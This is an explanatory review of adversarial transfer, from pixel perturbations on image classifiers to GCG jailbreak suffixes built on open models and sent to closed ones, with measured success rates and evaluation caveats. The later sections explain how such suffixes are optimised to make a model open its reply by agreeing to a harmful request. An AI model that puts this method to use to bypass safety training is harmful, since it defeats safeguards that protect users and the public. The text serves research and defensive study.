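# How attacks transfer between models: from image perturbations to jailbreak suffixes

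## What does it mean for an attack to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the textbook case, a program changes the pixels in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories) then labels the panda as a gibbon. An attack transfers when an input built against one model also works against another model that was not used to build it. Researchers first described this with image classifiers in 2013. Since 2023 they have studied the same effect in language models, where the altered input is text and the error is an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold.

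Transfer matters for security because attackers seldom have the weights of the model they want to attack. The standard methods need a gradient, which measures how each small change to the input would change the output, and computing it requires the weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can compute its gradients, which is called white-box access. When a company sells its model over the internet and keeps the weights private, outsiders have only black-box access. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attacker as one who can observe only the model's outputs.

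A transfer attack doesn't require access to the target model's gradients. The attacker builds the input on an open surrogate model and then submits it, unchanged, to the target. In the notation of *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a method constructs its alterations on a system L₀, and the attacker applies them to a target L. The attack is direct if L₀ = L and a transfer attack if L₀ ≠ L.

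Whether an attack transfers also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only when it gives a particular wrong label, such as "ostrich". A targeted attack therefore transfers only if both models make the same mistake. These terms are now fairly settled, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a taxonomy and glossary of the field, compiled for NIST, the US standards institute.

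### The first reports, from image classifiers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier mislabel an image. For an image x, a classifier f and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the change r that minimises ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel staying in its valid range. They found such changes for every network they tried, and most were hard to see. They then tested the altered images on networks they had not used in the search.

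In their most careful test, they split the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in MNIST into two halves. They trained two small networks of different shapes on one half, and a third network with the same shape as the first on the other half. Digits altered so that the first network misclassified all of them caused error rates of 26.2% on the network with a different shape and 5.9% on the network with different training data. Random noise of about the same size caused error rates of 2.6% and 2.4%.

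Those figures include errors the networks made without any attack. Both receiving networks misread 2.1% of the unaltered digits, so the attack added less than four percentage points on the network with different training data. The effect was also asymmetric, since digits altered against the second network produced only 6.25% errors on the first. Transfer was clearer when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged each change without altering its direction, raising its standard deviation from about 0.06 to 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Error rates on the two receiving networks rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new size still produced under 3%. The networks therefore shared a weakness to changes in particular directions rather than a general fragility.

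A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, which training reduces, θ is the model's weights, and y is the correct label. The method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In the simplest case, a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the step shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Later image attacks, including the momentum method MI-FGSM, repeat and refine this step.

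Goodfellow and colleagues also checked whether models that misclassify the same example give the same wrong answer. They used a deep network to make adversarial digits, then tested them on a much simpler classifier. When both models erred, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with roughly 11% for random picks among the nine wrong digits. Some of that agreement may come from ordinary resemblance between digits, since a damaged 4 looks like a 9 to most classifiers. But a radial basis function network, a quite different kind of model that responds only to inputs near stored patterns, agreed with the deep network just 54.3% of the time, so resemblance probably doesn't explain all of the agreement.

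Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a model outside their own laboratory, which neither earlier group had done. The target was a classifier that the company MetaMind trained and hosted for them. They started with a small set of images, generated synthetic variations, had the hosted model label them and trained a surrogate on those labels. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they built on the surrogate. In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) showed that the surrogate did not have to be a neural network. Using logistic regression, a far simpler technique, and 800 queries to each target, they made a model hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of their adversarial examples and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%.

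Besides progress, two differences help explain why these rates are so much higher than the 5.9% of 2013. First, in their local experiments, Papernot and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, roughly five times the typical change in the 2013 tests. Second, the attacks on hosted models used surrogates trained to imitate the target. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, explains that an attacker using this kind of surrogate can raise the rate with more effort, whereas one who trains a surrogate on independent data depends partly on luck.

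Transfer rates varied widely, even with large changes to the inputs. Papernot and colleagues measured rates above 94% between logistic regression models trained on separate data, while the lowest rate between neural networks was 49%. Rates varied more when the source and target models used different machine learning techniques. Decision trees misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on the source model, and the neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%.

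### From wrong labels to harmful answers

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model then predicts one token after another. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model trained this way usually gives a short apology instead of an answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets an answer despite this training. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as adversarial text that bypasses a model's safeguards to generate harmful content.

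Early jailbreaks were mostly handwritten. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the work with a search method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It produces an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that the attacker appends to a request. The search runs on open models and looks for tokens that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, on the expectation that it will then continue to comply.

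Such a suffix can also be universal, meaning that one string works on many requests. Universality is separate from transfer. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests to the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it then worked on 84% of 100 new requests to the same model. This experiment showed universality but didn't test transfer, because it involved only one model.

Jailbreaks and altered images have a common ancestry, but they pose the attacker different problems.

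| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Pixel values, which can move by tiny amounts | Tokens, which the attacker can only add, remove or swap whole |
| Limit on the change | A small cap per pixel, for example 8/255 of the full range | None, beyond the length of text the model accepts |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | A harmful answer, often a long one |
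| Possible outputs | A fixed list of classes | Any text |
| How to check | Compare the label with the correct one | Ask a person, a list of phrases or another model |

The limit on pixel changes is a proxy for the condition that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. If an attacker repaints the cat until it becomes a dog, "dog" is the right label and the attack has exposed no error. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks need no such condition, because the developer wants no harmful answer whatever the input was. Jain and colleagues add that nobody looks over chat messages before the model receives them, so an attacker gains little by making the alteration invisible.

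Finding an adversarial suffix is hard even though the attacker can choose its tokens freely. An image attack can adjust a pixel in small steps, but a text attack has to swap one whole token for another, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which swap will help. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks. Attackers therefore have a strong incentive to reuse a suffix on other models.

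The goals of image attacks and jailbreaks also differ. A jailbreak resembles a targeted image attack in that the attacker needs a specific kind of output, an answer to the request rather than a garbled reply. But it is less strict, because many different answers would count as success. Comparing transfer rates for images and jailbreaks therefore requires knowing whether the image figure is for targeted or untargeted attacks, and even then the comparison is imperfect.

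### Counting successes

Most evidence on transfer is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge marks as successful. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge J takes a request P and the system's response R and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. For an image classifier, J only compares two labels. For a language model, J can be a person, a list of phrases or another language model, and the choice can change the success rate considerably.

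The crudest judge searches the response for stock refusal phrases and records a success when it finds none. Rando and colleagues object that this counts harmless responses as successful attacks. The problem is especially serious for adversarial suffixes, because gibberish can confuse a model without making it comply. When Zou and colleagues joined several suffixes into one long string, GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification. A phrase-matching judge would find no refusal there and could score the reply as a jailbreak. Zou and colleagues' stated criterion was stricter. It required a reasonable attempt at carrying out the request, with human judgement where necessary.

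Language model judges, which can compare a response with the request and mark nonsense as a failure, have largely replaced phrase matching. Rando and colleagues note that these judges perform worse than human ones and that attackers may be able to manipulate them. They also point out that a defence that filters outputs with something similar to the judge will score almost perfectly, whether or not it stops the attacks that the judge misses. Human judges can also be wrong, since a non-expert can't easily tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work.

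The number of tries matters too, and is easier for readers to miss. For most of the closed models, Zou and colleagues switched off randomness so that a request would get a stable answer. For Google's PaLM-2, they drew eight answers per request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. An attack that works 10% of the time on a single try would succeed at least once in eight independent tries 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). Chouldechova and colleagues liken this sort of mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A table that mixes the two kinds of rate is little help in judging which model is safer.

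Even with a good judge and equal tries, the raw success rate overstates the attack's effect, because models sometimes comply with harmful requests without an attack. Zou and colleagues sent 388 harmful requests to several closed models from 2023 with nothing appended. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them and GPT-4 with 8.0%. The better of two suffixes built on the open model Vicuna raised those rates to 34.3% and 34.5%. Subtracting the rates without an attack gives an increase of 32.5 points on GPT-3.5 and 26.5 on GPT-4. That six-point difference is not large for 388 requests, but it doesn't show in the raw rates.

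An even stricter baseline in the same data is a plain instruction to open the answer agreeably, which raised the success rate on GPT-4 to 13.1% without any optimisation. The optimised suffix scored 21.4 percentage points higher than that. Much like random noise in the 2013 digit experiments, this control separates the effect of the search from the effect of changing the input at all.

Subtracting one average from another is a rough correction. It is more precise to follow each input and count only those that the target handled properly before the attack. Papernot and colleagues came close to this in their formal definition of transfer, which counts the inputs on which the target's answer changes. However, the rates they reported count every misclassification, including inputs that the target would have got wrong anyway. With language models, the attacked and unattacked runs also need the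 same judge, the same number of tries and the same version of the model. Researchers often can't control the version because, as Rando and colleagues complain, companies update their closed models without announcing it.

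## How did surrogate ensembles and momentum make image attacks transfer?

By 2017, attackers had two standard methods for attacking an image classifier through a surrogate, and both had a serious fault. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from 2014, moves every pixel by the full permitted amount ε in a single step.

The iterative version, I-FGSM, divides the same allowance into T steps of size α = ε/T and recomputes the gradient of the loss J before each one. It starts from the unaltered image, x*₀ = x, and repeats

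x*ₜ₊₁ = x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x*ₜ, y))

With T = 1 this is FGSM. Recomputing the gradient makes the attack much stronger on the surrogate but weaker on other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. Their surrogate was Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. A single step fooled Inception-v3 72.3% of the time and a related network, Inception-v4, 28.2% of the time. Ten steps fooled Inception-v3 on every image, but fooled Inception-v4 only 22.8% of the time.

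Dong and colleagues describe the problem in terms borrowed from model training. A single step underfits because it relies on the loss rising in a straight line, which it doesn't do over a large change. Taking many steps overfits, because each step greedily follows the surrogate's loss and the image ends up at a local maximum (a point that no small adjustment improves) specific to that surrogate. In their experiments, I-FGSM's success on other models gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten.

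### Momentum

The remedy came from the training of neural networks, where optimisers have long kept a running record of past gradients so that small bumps and dips don't trap them. MI-FGSM, the momentum version of the attack, keeps such a record g, which starts at zero:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(x*ₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x*ₜ, y)‖₁

x*ₜ₊₁ = x*ₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old record is kept at each step. When μ = 0, none of it is kept and the method reduces to I-FGSM, while at μ = 1 the record is the sum of all gradients so far. Raw gradients vary a lot in size from one step to the next, so the method divides each one by the sum of its absolute values to put them on the same scale.

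A two-pixel image is enough to show the difference. Suppose that the normalised gradients at three successive steps are (0.7, 0.3), (0.8, −0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), and that μ = 1.

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM moves the pixels by | Record g | MI-FGSM moves the pixels by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (+α, +α) | (0.7, 0.3) | (+α, +α) |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.2) | (+α, −α) | (1.5, 0.1) | (+α, +α) |
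| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+α, +α) | (2.1, 0.5) | (+α, +α) |

I-FGSM reverses the second pixel at step two and finishes with that pixel only α from where it began. MI-FGSM keeps moving the pixel in its original direction despite the negative gradient, for a total of 3α. (In a real attack, the two methods would have different gradients after step two because their images would differ.) This works only if the decay factor μ is large enough. With μ = 0.5, the second pixel's accumulated gradient at step two would be 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, and MI-FGSM would reverse the pixel too. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that success on other models peaked at around 1.

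"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" also compared the directions of successive changes to the image and found them more alike with momentum than without. This fits the idea that steadier updates keep the image from getting stuck in poor local maxima specific to the surrogate. The paper also mentions that momentum may help by producing a larger total change within the same limit, since pixels that don't reverse direction end up further from their starting values, and larger changes transfer better. Its results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation, because MI-FGSM transferred much better than FGSM, which already moves every pixel by the full ε, the most the limit allows.

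The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all the tested models classified correctly. The attack ran for ten steps and could change each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Momentum raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8% when attacks made on Inception-v3 were transferred to Inception-v4. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, tested the same pair of networks with a slightly tighter limit and got 14.8% without momentum and 36.6% with it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, got 20.3% and 44.5%. Absolute rates differ with the settings, but momentum more than doubled transfer in all three studies without extra gradient computations.

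Momentum helped much less against models with a defence. Dong and colleagues tested three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples built on several other models to the training data. No attack built on a single surrogate fooled any of the three more than 26.1% of the time, even with momentum.

### Surrogate ensembles

Attacking several surrogates at once is an older idea than adding momentum. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) turned to it in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* after finding that targeted attacks rarely transferred. They used five ImageNet classifiers (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs, and gave each photograph a wrong target label far in meaning from the correct one. Images optimised on one classifier always made that classifier give the target label, but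 the other classifiers gave it in only 0% to 4% of cases. Untargeted attacks under similar conditions transferred 61% to 95% of the time.

How classifiers divide up the space of possible images partly explains which attacks transfer. Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the labels that each classifier gave across a flat slice through that space, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. The boundaries of the regions where the classifiers recognised the fish closely matched, so a change that moved the image out of one region usually moved it out of the others, which is enough for an untargeted attack. Further out, the classifiers disagreed about which wrong label applied. Each slice contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, which helps explain why a one-step attack, which can only move an image along a single line, could seldom reach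 a chosen label even on its own surrogate.

The gradients of different classifiers were almost at right angles to one another, which suggested that attacks would not transfer easily. VGG-16 also had a small hole, inside the region where it recognised the fish, in which it failed to do so. The other classifiers had no such hole, so an attack that stops there fools only VGG-16. Dong and colleagues argued that momentum helps an attack escape this kind of trap.

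Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image which fools several models is more likely to fool another. They optimised each image against four of the classifiers together and tested it on the fifth. The held-out classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 38% to 46% of cases when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. A held-out ResNet had two close relatives among its surrogates, so the VGG-16 and GoogLeNet figures are a better guide to an unfamiliar target. The changes to the images were also about a third larger than in the single-surrogate tests, but enlarging the single-surrogate changes hadn't helped. Untargeted ensemble attacks fooled the held-out classifier in 94% to 100% of cases, with smaller changes than in the single-surrogate tests.

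They then sent the images to Clarifai, a commercial classification service whose models and training data were unknown to them. Clarifai returned labels close in meaning to the target for 2% of the targeted images built on VGG-16 alone and 18% of those built on four classifiers. Liu and colleagues had to judge closeness by eye because Clarifai used its own set of labels.

To attack several surrogates with one image, the attacker has to combine them into a single loss. A classifier first computes logits, its raw scores lₖ(x) for each category, then converts these into probabilities pₖ(x) with a function called softmax. The loss Jₖ compares those probabilities with the label. With weights wₖ that add up to one, the attacker can average at any of these points:

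- **Logits:** l(x) = Σ wₖlₖ(x), followed by one softmax and one loss
- **Predictions:** p(x) = Σ wₖpₖ(x), followed by one loss
- **Loss:** J(x, y) = Σ wₖJₖ(x, y)

Liu and colleagues had averaged predictions. To compare all three options, Dong and colleagues held out each of four normally trained networks in turn and attacked the other three with MI-FGSM. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled the held-out network, next to the best result from any single surrogate.

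| Held-out target | Best single surrogate | Loss | Predictions | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 69.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 87.9 |
| Inception-v4 | 62.1 | 72.5 | 77.4 | 81.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 54.9 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6 | 65.2 | 67.0 | 69.6 |

Averaging logits did best in every comparison, beating averaged predictions by 2.6 to 4.6 points and averaged losses by 4.4 to 8.7. Dong and colleagues give only a general reason, that logits preserve fine detail in the models' outputs. A small calculation suggests a more specific one. Suppose there are two equally weighted surrogates and two categories, and one surrogate gives the correct label a probability of 99.75% while the other gives it 50%. If the attacker averages predictions, the combined loss is about 100 times more sensitive to the undecided surrogate's logits than to the confident one's. If the attacker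 averages losses, the ratio is about 200. Either way, the attack mostly targets the surrogate it is already close to fooling. If the attacker averages logits, the loss is equally sensitive to both surrogates, because its gradient with respect to surrogate k's logits is wₖ(softmax(l) − 1ᵧ), where l is the weighted average of the surrogates' logits and 1ᵧ has a one for the correct label and zeros elsewhere. Surrogate k's own confidence affects this gradient only through l, which is the same for both surrogates.

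How the surrogates are fused matters less than using an ensemble at all. Without momentum, attacks from the best single surrogate succeeded against Inception-v3 37.8% of the time. Adding momentum raised the rate to 69.8%, while fusing the logits of three surrogates without momentum raised it to 72.1%. Using both raised it to 87.9%. Each technique alone added more than 30 points, but together they added about 50, less than the sum of their separate gains, as one would expect if both reduce the same overfitting.

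Adversarially trained networks remained harder to fool. Dong and colleagues attacked them using six surrogates, two of which had the same kind of defence as the target, and ran the attack for 20 steps. Between 23.3% and 40.3% of the images fooled the held-out network, compared with 9.9% to 18.7% for the same ensembles without momentum. An attacker whose surrogates all lacked the defence would presumably have done worse.

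### The 2017 competition and the comparison with training

Dong and colleagues entered MI-FGSM in a competition at NeurIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. The competition had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The organisers supplied 5,000 ImageNet-style images, capped the change to any pixel at a value between 4 and 16, and ran every attack against every defence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the official report, puts the share of adversarial examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. It recommends an ensemble of surrogates for attackers who can't query the target.

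Both winning attacks combined momentum with logit fusion or a similar weighted ensemble. The untargeted entry used eight surrogates, half of them adversarially trained, and weighted them equally except for one, which had a quarter of the weight of each of the others. The targeted entry used two surrogates and 40 steps when the perturbation limit was below 8, and five surrogates and 20 steps when it was larger. Most of the five were adversarially trained, which makes sense when the targets are other people's defences.

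To explain why their methods worked, Dong and colleagues compared building an adversarial example to training a model. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit a fixed set of data, while an attack adjusts an image to fool a fixed set of surrogates. An image that fools only its surrogates is like a model that has memorised its training data, and transfer corresponds to generalisation, the ability to handle new cases. Momentum and more data usually help a model generalise, just as momentum and more surrogates help an image transfer. This is an analogy rather than a theory, but it can be tested, because other techniques that improve generalisation should also improve transfer.

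Data augmentation is an obvious candidate. Developers who train image classifiers routinely resize, crop or rotate the training pictures so that the model can't rely on incidental details. Xie and colleagues applied the idea to attacks and called it input diversity. At each step, with a probability of one half, they resized the current image at random and padded it with a random border before computing the gradient. They used 5,000 photographs and a limit of 15. Their figures, in percent, allow a direct comparison with momentum:

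| Target and surrogates | Neither | Input diversity | Momentum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, one surrogate | 14.8 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 63.9 |
| Inception-v4, six surrogates | 36.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 80.6 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, one surrogate | 3.3 | 5.5 | 8.9 | 14.3 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, six surrogates | 12.9 | 36.3 | 22.8 | 44.6 |

Momentum and input diversity helped about equally against an ordinary target, but input diversity helped considerably more against an adversarially trained target when the attack used six surrogates. As the analogy predicts, raising the probability of a transformation lowered success on the surrogates and raised it on held-out models. The advantage of adding momentum to input diversity shrank as Xie and colleagues allowed more steps, which suggests that momentum matters most when an attack has few steps.

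They also rebuilt the competition's top three defences, added three of the organisers' baseline models, and reported that MI-FGSM with input diversity fooled the six models 73.0% of the time on average, against 66.4% for the winning entry. Those averages overstate how well both attacks transfer, because all three baseline models were in the surrogate ensemble and both attacks fooled them more than 90% of the time. Against the top three defences alone, the averages are 51.4% with input diversity and 35.7% without.

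Attack success varied widely between defences. The winning defence, a denoising network from a team that included Dong and Liao, let through only 14.9% of the images from the winning attack and 20.0% when input diversity was added. Input diversity raised success most against the runner-up, from 45.7% to 69.8%. That defence randomly resizes and pads images, the same transformation used to create the attack images. This match can't fully explain the gains, because success also rose from 46.6% to 64.4% against the third-placed defence, which relied on other transformations such as rotation and JPEG compression.

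Later work added more transformations. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) describes optimising an image so that it still fools models when shifted by a few pixels. Combined with input diversity and four surrogates fused by logits, this method fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, even though none of the surrogates had a defence. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) describes a general method in which MI-FGSM computes its gradients at every step on several copies of the image, altered by any kind of augmentation. The search then raises the expected loss over the altered versions and depends less on how the surrogate reacts to one exact image.

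### What fairer comparisons found

By the early 2020s the literature contained dozens of methods, including several variants of momentum, and most had outperformed at least one other method in their own paper. Wang, Lin and colleagues compared some of the momentum variants on transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, where ordinary MI-FGSM had a success rate of 44.5%. Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum would move the image, raised this to 51.9%. Looking ahead along only the latest gradient raised it to 60.2%. Their enhanced version, which averages the gradients at 11 points around the current image, reached 72.7%, but it computes 11 gradients for each one that MI-FGSM computes, so it uses much more computation for the same number of steps.

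Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) objected in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that many methods had been shown to help only when added to plain I-FGSM, and that momentum or augmentation might have brought the same benefit more simply. They used ten varied classifiers as both surrogates and targets, with 5,000 photographs, 100 steps and a perturbation limit of 8, and searched combinations of augmentations and optimisers. They measured how many altered images the targets still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

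The three best combinations left the targets with accuracies of 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%. They differed only in which version of momentum they used, the latest-gradient version, the Nesterov version or the 2017 original. A refinement that had strengthened the attack by almost 16 points on one pair of networks added only 0.04 points on average once the attack used good augmentation and more steps. More augmentation generally helped, but adding random scaling to the best combination made the attack slightly weaker, and adding a method that mixes in other pictures weakened it further.

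Li and colleagues also found that earlier studies had made the targets slightly too easy to fool. Many had fed altered images straight into the classifier, whereas deployed systems usually resize and crop images first. Adding these steps raised the targets' average accuracy under the I-FGSM attack from 86.16% to 87.79%.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering more than 100 attacks. Most of the untargeted attacks used one surrogate (ResNet-50), 1,000 images, a perturbation limit of 16 and ten steps. The targets included convolutional networks (which scan a picture with small filters), vision transformers (which divide it into patches and relate these to one another) and five defences. The published averages count the surrogate as a target. Without it, FGSM fooled the other models 28.7% of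 the time, I-FGSM 21.7% and MI-FGSM 33.1%. Even with these newer targets, I-FGSM still transfers less well than FGSM, as it did in 2017, and momentum still improves on both.

Wang, Ge and colleagues credit momentum with reducing overfitting to the surrogate, and they use MI-FGSM as the default base for most other kinds of attack. The gain depends heavily on the target model. Momentum raised the success rate from 17.7% to 37.4% on Inception-v3, but only from 7.5% to 14.5% on the basic vision transformer. It made almost no difference on an adversarially trained model (39.7% against 40.6%). FGSM scored 40.0% on that model. These similar rates probably reflect mistakes the model makes even without an attack, since the benchmark counts every wrong label as a success.

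MI-FGSM is now a fairly weak baseline. Adding input diversity raised its average, again excluding the surrogate, to 45.6%. The strongest method that improves the gradients reached 75.7% by looking for changes that keep working when the image moves a little. The strongest augmentation method reached 90.4%. Newer methods weren't reliably better, and at least one later variant, AI-FGTM, scored below MI-FGSM. Researchers still publish small refinements of momentum. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports a version that beats MI-FGSM by 1.0 to 4.3 points when ResNet-34 is the surrogate.

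In the benchmark, attacks transferred better from an ensemble than from a single network. Wang, Ge and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks together, and their average success on the nine targets outside the ensemble was 52.2%, compared with 27.7% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. On the basic vision transformer, the rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2%, which is still low for four surrogates. Adding more convolutional networks evidently doesn't make up for the lack of a transformer in the ensemble.

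They also conclude that methods which adjust the weights or gradients do better than equal weighting, but their results hardly support this. Of the four methods they cite, one beat the plain average of surrogates by 0.3 points and the other three fell below it. An attack that samples many slightly different versions of a surrogate did best by a clear margin, which looks more like evidence for varying the surrogates than for weighting them cleverly.

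### Targeted attacks since 2017

Momentum and ensembles helped targeted attacks less than the competition result might suggest. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues tripled the limit on pixel changes to 48 and attacked six surrogates at once. A normally trained held-out network gave the chosen label for 11.4% to 17.6% of the images with momentum, and for 3.3% to 9.0% without it. The rate stayed below 1% on adversarially trained networks. Citing Liu and colleagues, they called targeted transfer from a single surrogate impossible for a classifier with as many categories as ImageNet.

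A good targeted attack no longer needs an ensemble. Wang, Ge and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps, with the usual perturbation limit of 16 and ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. L2T, which learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step, did best on average. The seven other undefended networks gave its images the chosen label between 41.5% and 93.6% of the time, depending on the network. Most of the progress since 2016 has therefore come from augmentation and longer searches.

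Defences still make a large difference. L2T succeeded less than 3% of the time against four of the five defences that Wang, Ge and colleagues tested. Against the fifth, the denoising network that had won the defence track in 2017, it obtained the chosen label 86.8% of the time. Another attack, OPS, was strangely more successful against the defences (36.3% to 70.0%) than against the undefended networks other than its surrogate (13.0% to 34.3%). That result should be independently replicated before anyone relies on it.

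## How far did optimised jailbreak suffixes transfer to other language models?

GCG, the search method of Zou and colleagues, has to swap whole tokens, so it can't follow a gradient in small steps as an image attack does. It uses the gradient only to suggest swaps, then tests a sample of them on the surrogate.

### How GCG finds a suffix

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that made a model more likely to begin its reply with a sentence that agrees to the request and repeats it. One complete harmful answer would have been a less suitable target, because any request has many possible answers and the text of one would not help in finding a suffix that works on other requests. The repetition matters because a suffix could also produce a bare word of agreement by changing the subject, which would not help the attacker.

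If x is the request with its suffix, and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the agreeing sentence, the loss is

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

This is large when the model is unlikely to open its reply that way, and it approaches zero as the agreeing sentence becomes certain.

GCG lowers the loss by changing one suffix token at a time. In each round it computes the gradient at every position in the suffix, which gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if a different token were there. It shortlists the swaps with the best estimates, runs the surrogate on a random sample of them to find the true loss, and makes the swap with the lowest loss.

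A toy example shows why the real evaluation is needed. Suppose each token has a position e on a line and the loss is −e + e². The current token is at e = 0, where the slope is −1, and the only alternatives are at 0.3 and 2.

| Candidate token | Change the gradient predicts | True change |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 + 0.09 = −0.21 |
| e = 2 | −2 | −2 + 4 = +2 |

The token at 2 ranks first by gradient, but choosing it would make the loss much worse. Evaluating both candidates shows that the token at 0.3 is better. An image attack could avoid the problem by moving to e = 0.01, where the predicted change of −0.01 is close to the true change of −0.0099, but a text attack can't do this because there is no token at 0.01.

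Two earlier methods, HotFlip (2017) and AutoPrompt (2020), had used gradients to propose swaps in text. AutoPrompt picks one position in each round and tests replacements only there, while GCG samples from all positions at once. This small change greatly raised the success rate when Zou and colleagues tried to make open models produce exact harmful strings. With the same number of evaluations per round, AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the strings on Vicuna-7B and GCG for 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 3% and 57%.

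The gradient may contribute less to GCG's success than the method's name suggests. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) replaced GCG's gradient-based proposals with random ones and kept everything else the same. In their tests on a small open model operating tools such as email, attacks using random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for gradient-based ones. At least in that setting, most of GCG's success seems to have come from testing the proposals on the model.

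### The 2023 results and how to count them

To make suffixes that would transfer, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over 25 requests and several open models. They built two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and a third on those two models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open model. They then tested each suffix, and all three joined together, on 388 new requests. The table gives success rates in percent.

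| Target | Best single suffix | Three suffixes joined | Any of the four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 37.6 | 38.4 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 36.1 | 14.4 | 66.0 |

People usually quote the figures in the last column. These count a request as a success if at least one of the four strings gets a harmful answer, so they are at least as high as the best string's rate, and higher when other strings work on requests where that one fails. On GPT-3.5, the other three strings add only seven points to the joined string's rate, bringing it to 86.6%. On PaLM-2, no single string did better than 36.1%, and counting any success nearly doubled the rate to 66.0%. But PaLM-2 gave eight answers for each string, so its rate reflects up to 32 answers per request, compared with four per request for GPT-4.

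This way of counting suits an attacker who can retry freely. It's less suitable for testing whether a weakness found in one model also exists in another, because each extra string is another chance to hit a weakness.

Extra tries can raise success rates even without an attack. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent each of 100 harmful requests to several models repeatedly, with nothing added and random sampling on. Vicuna gave at least one harmful answer to 58% of the requests within five tries, 83% within 15 and 98% within 80. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 46%, 56% and 67%.

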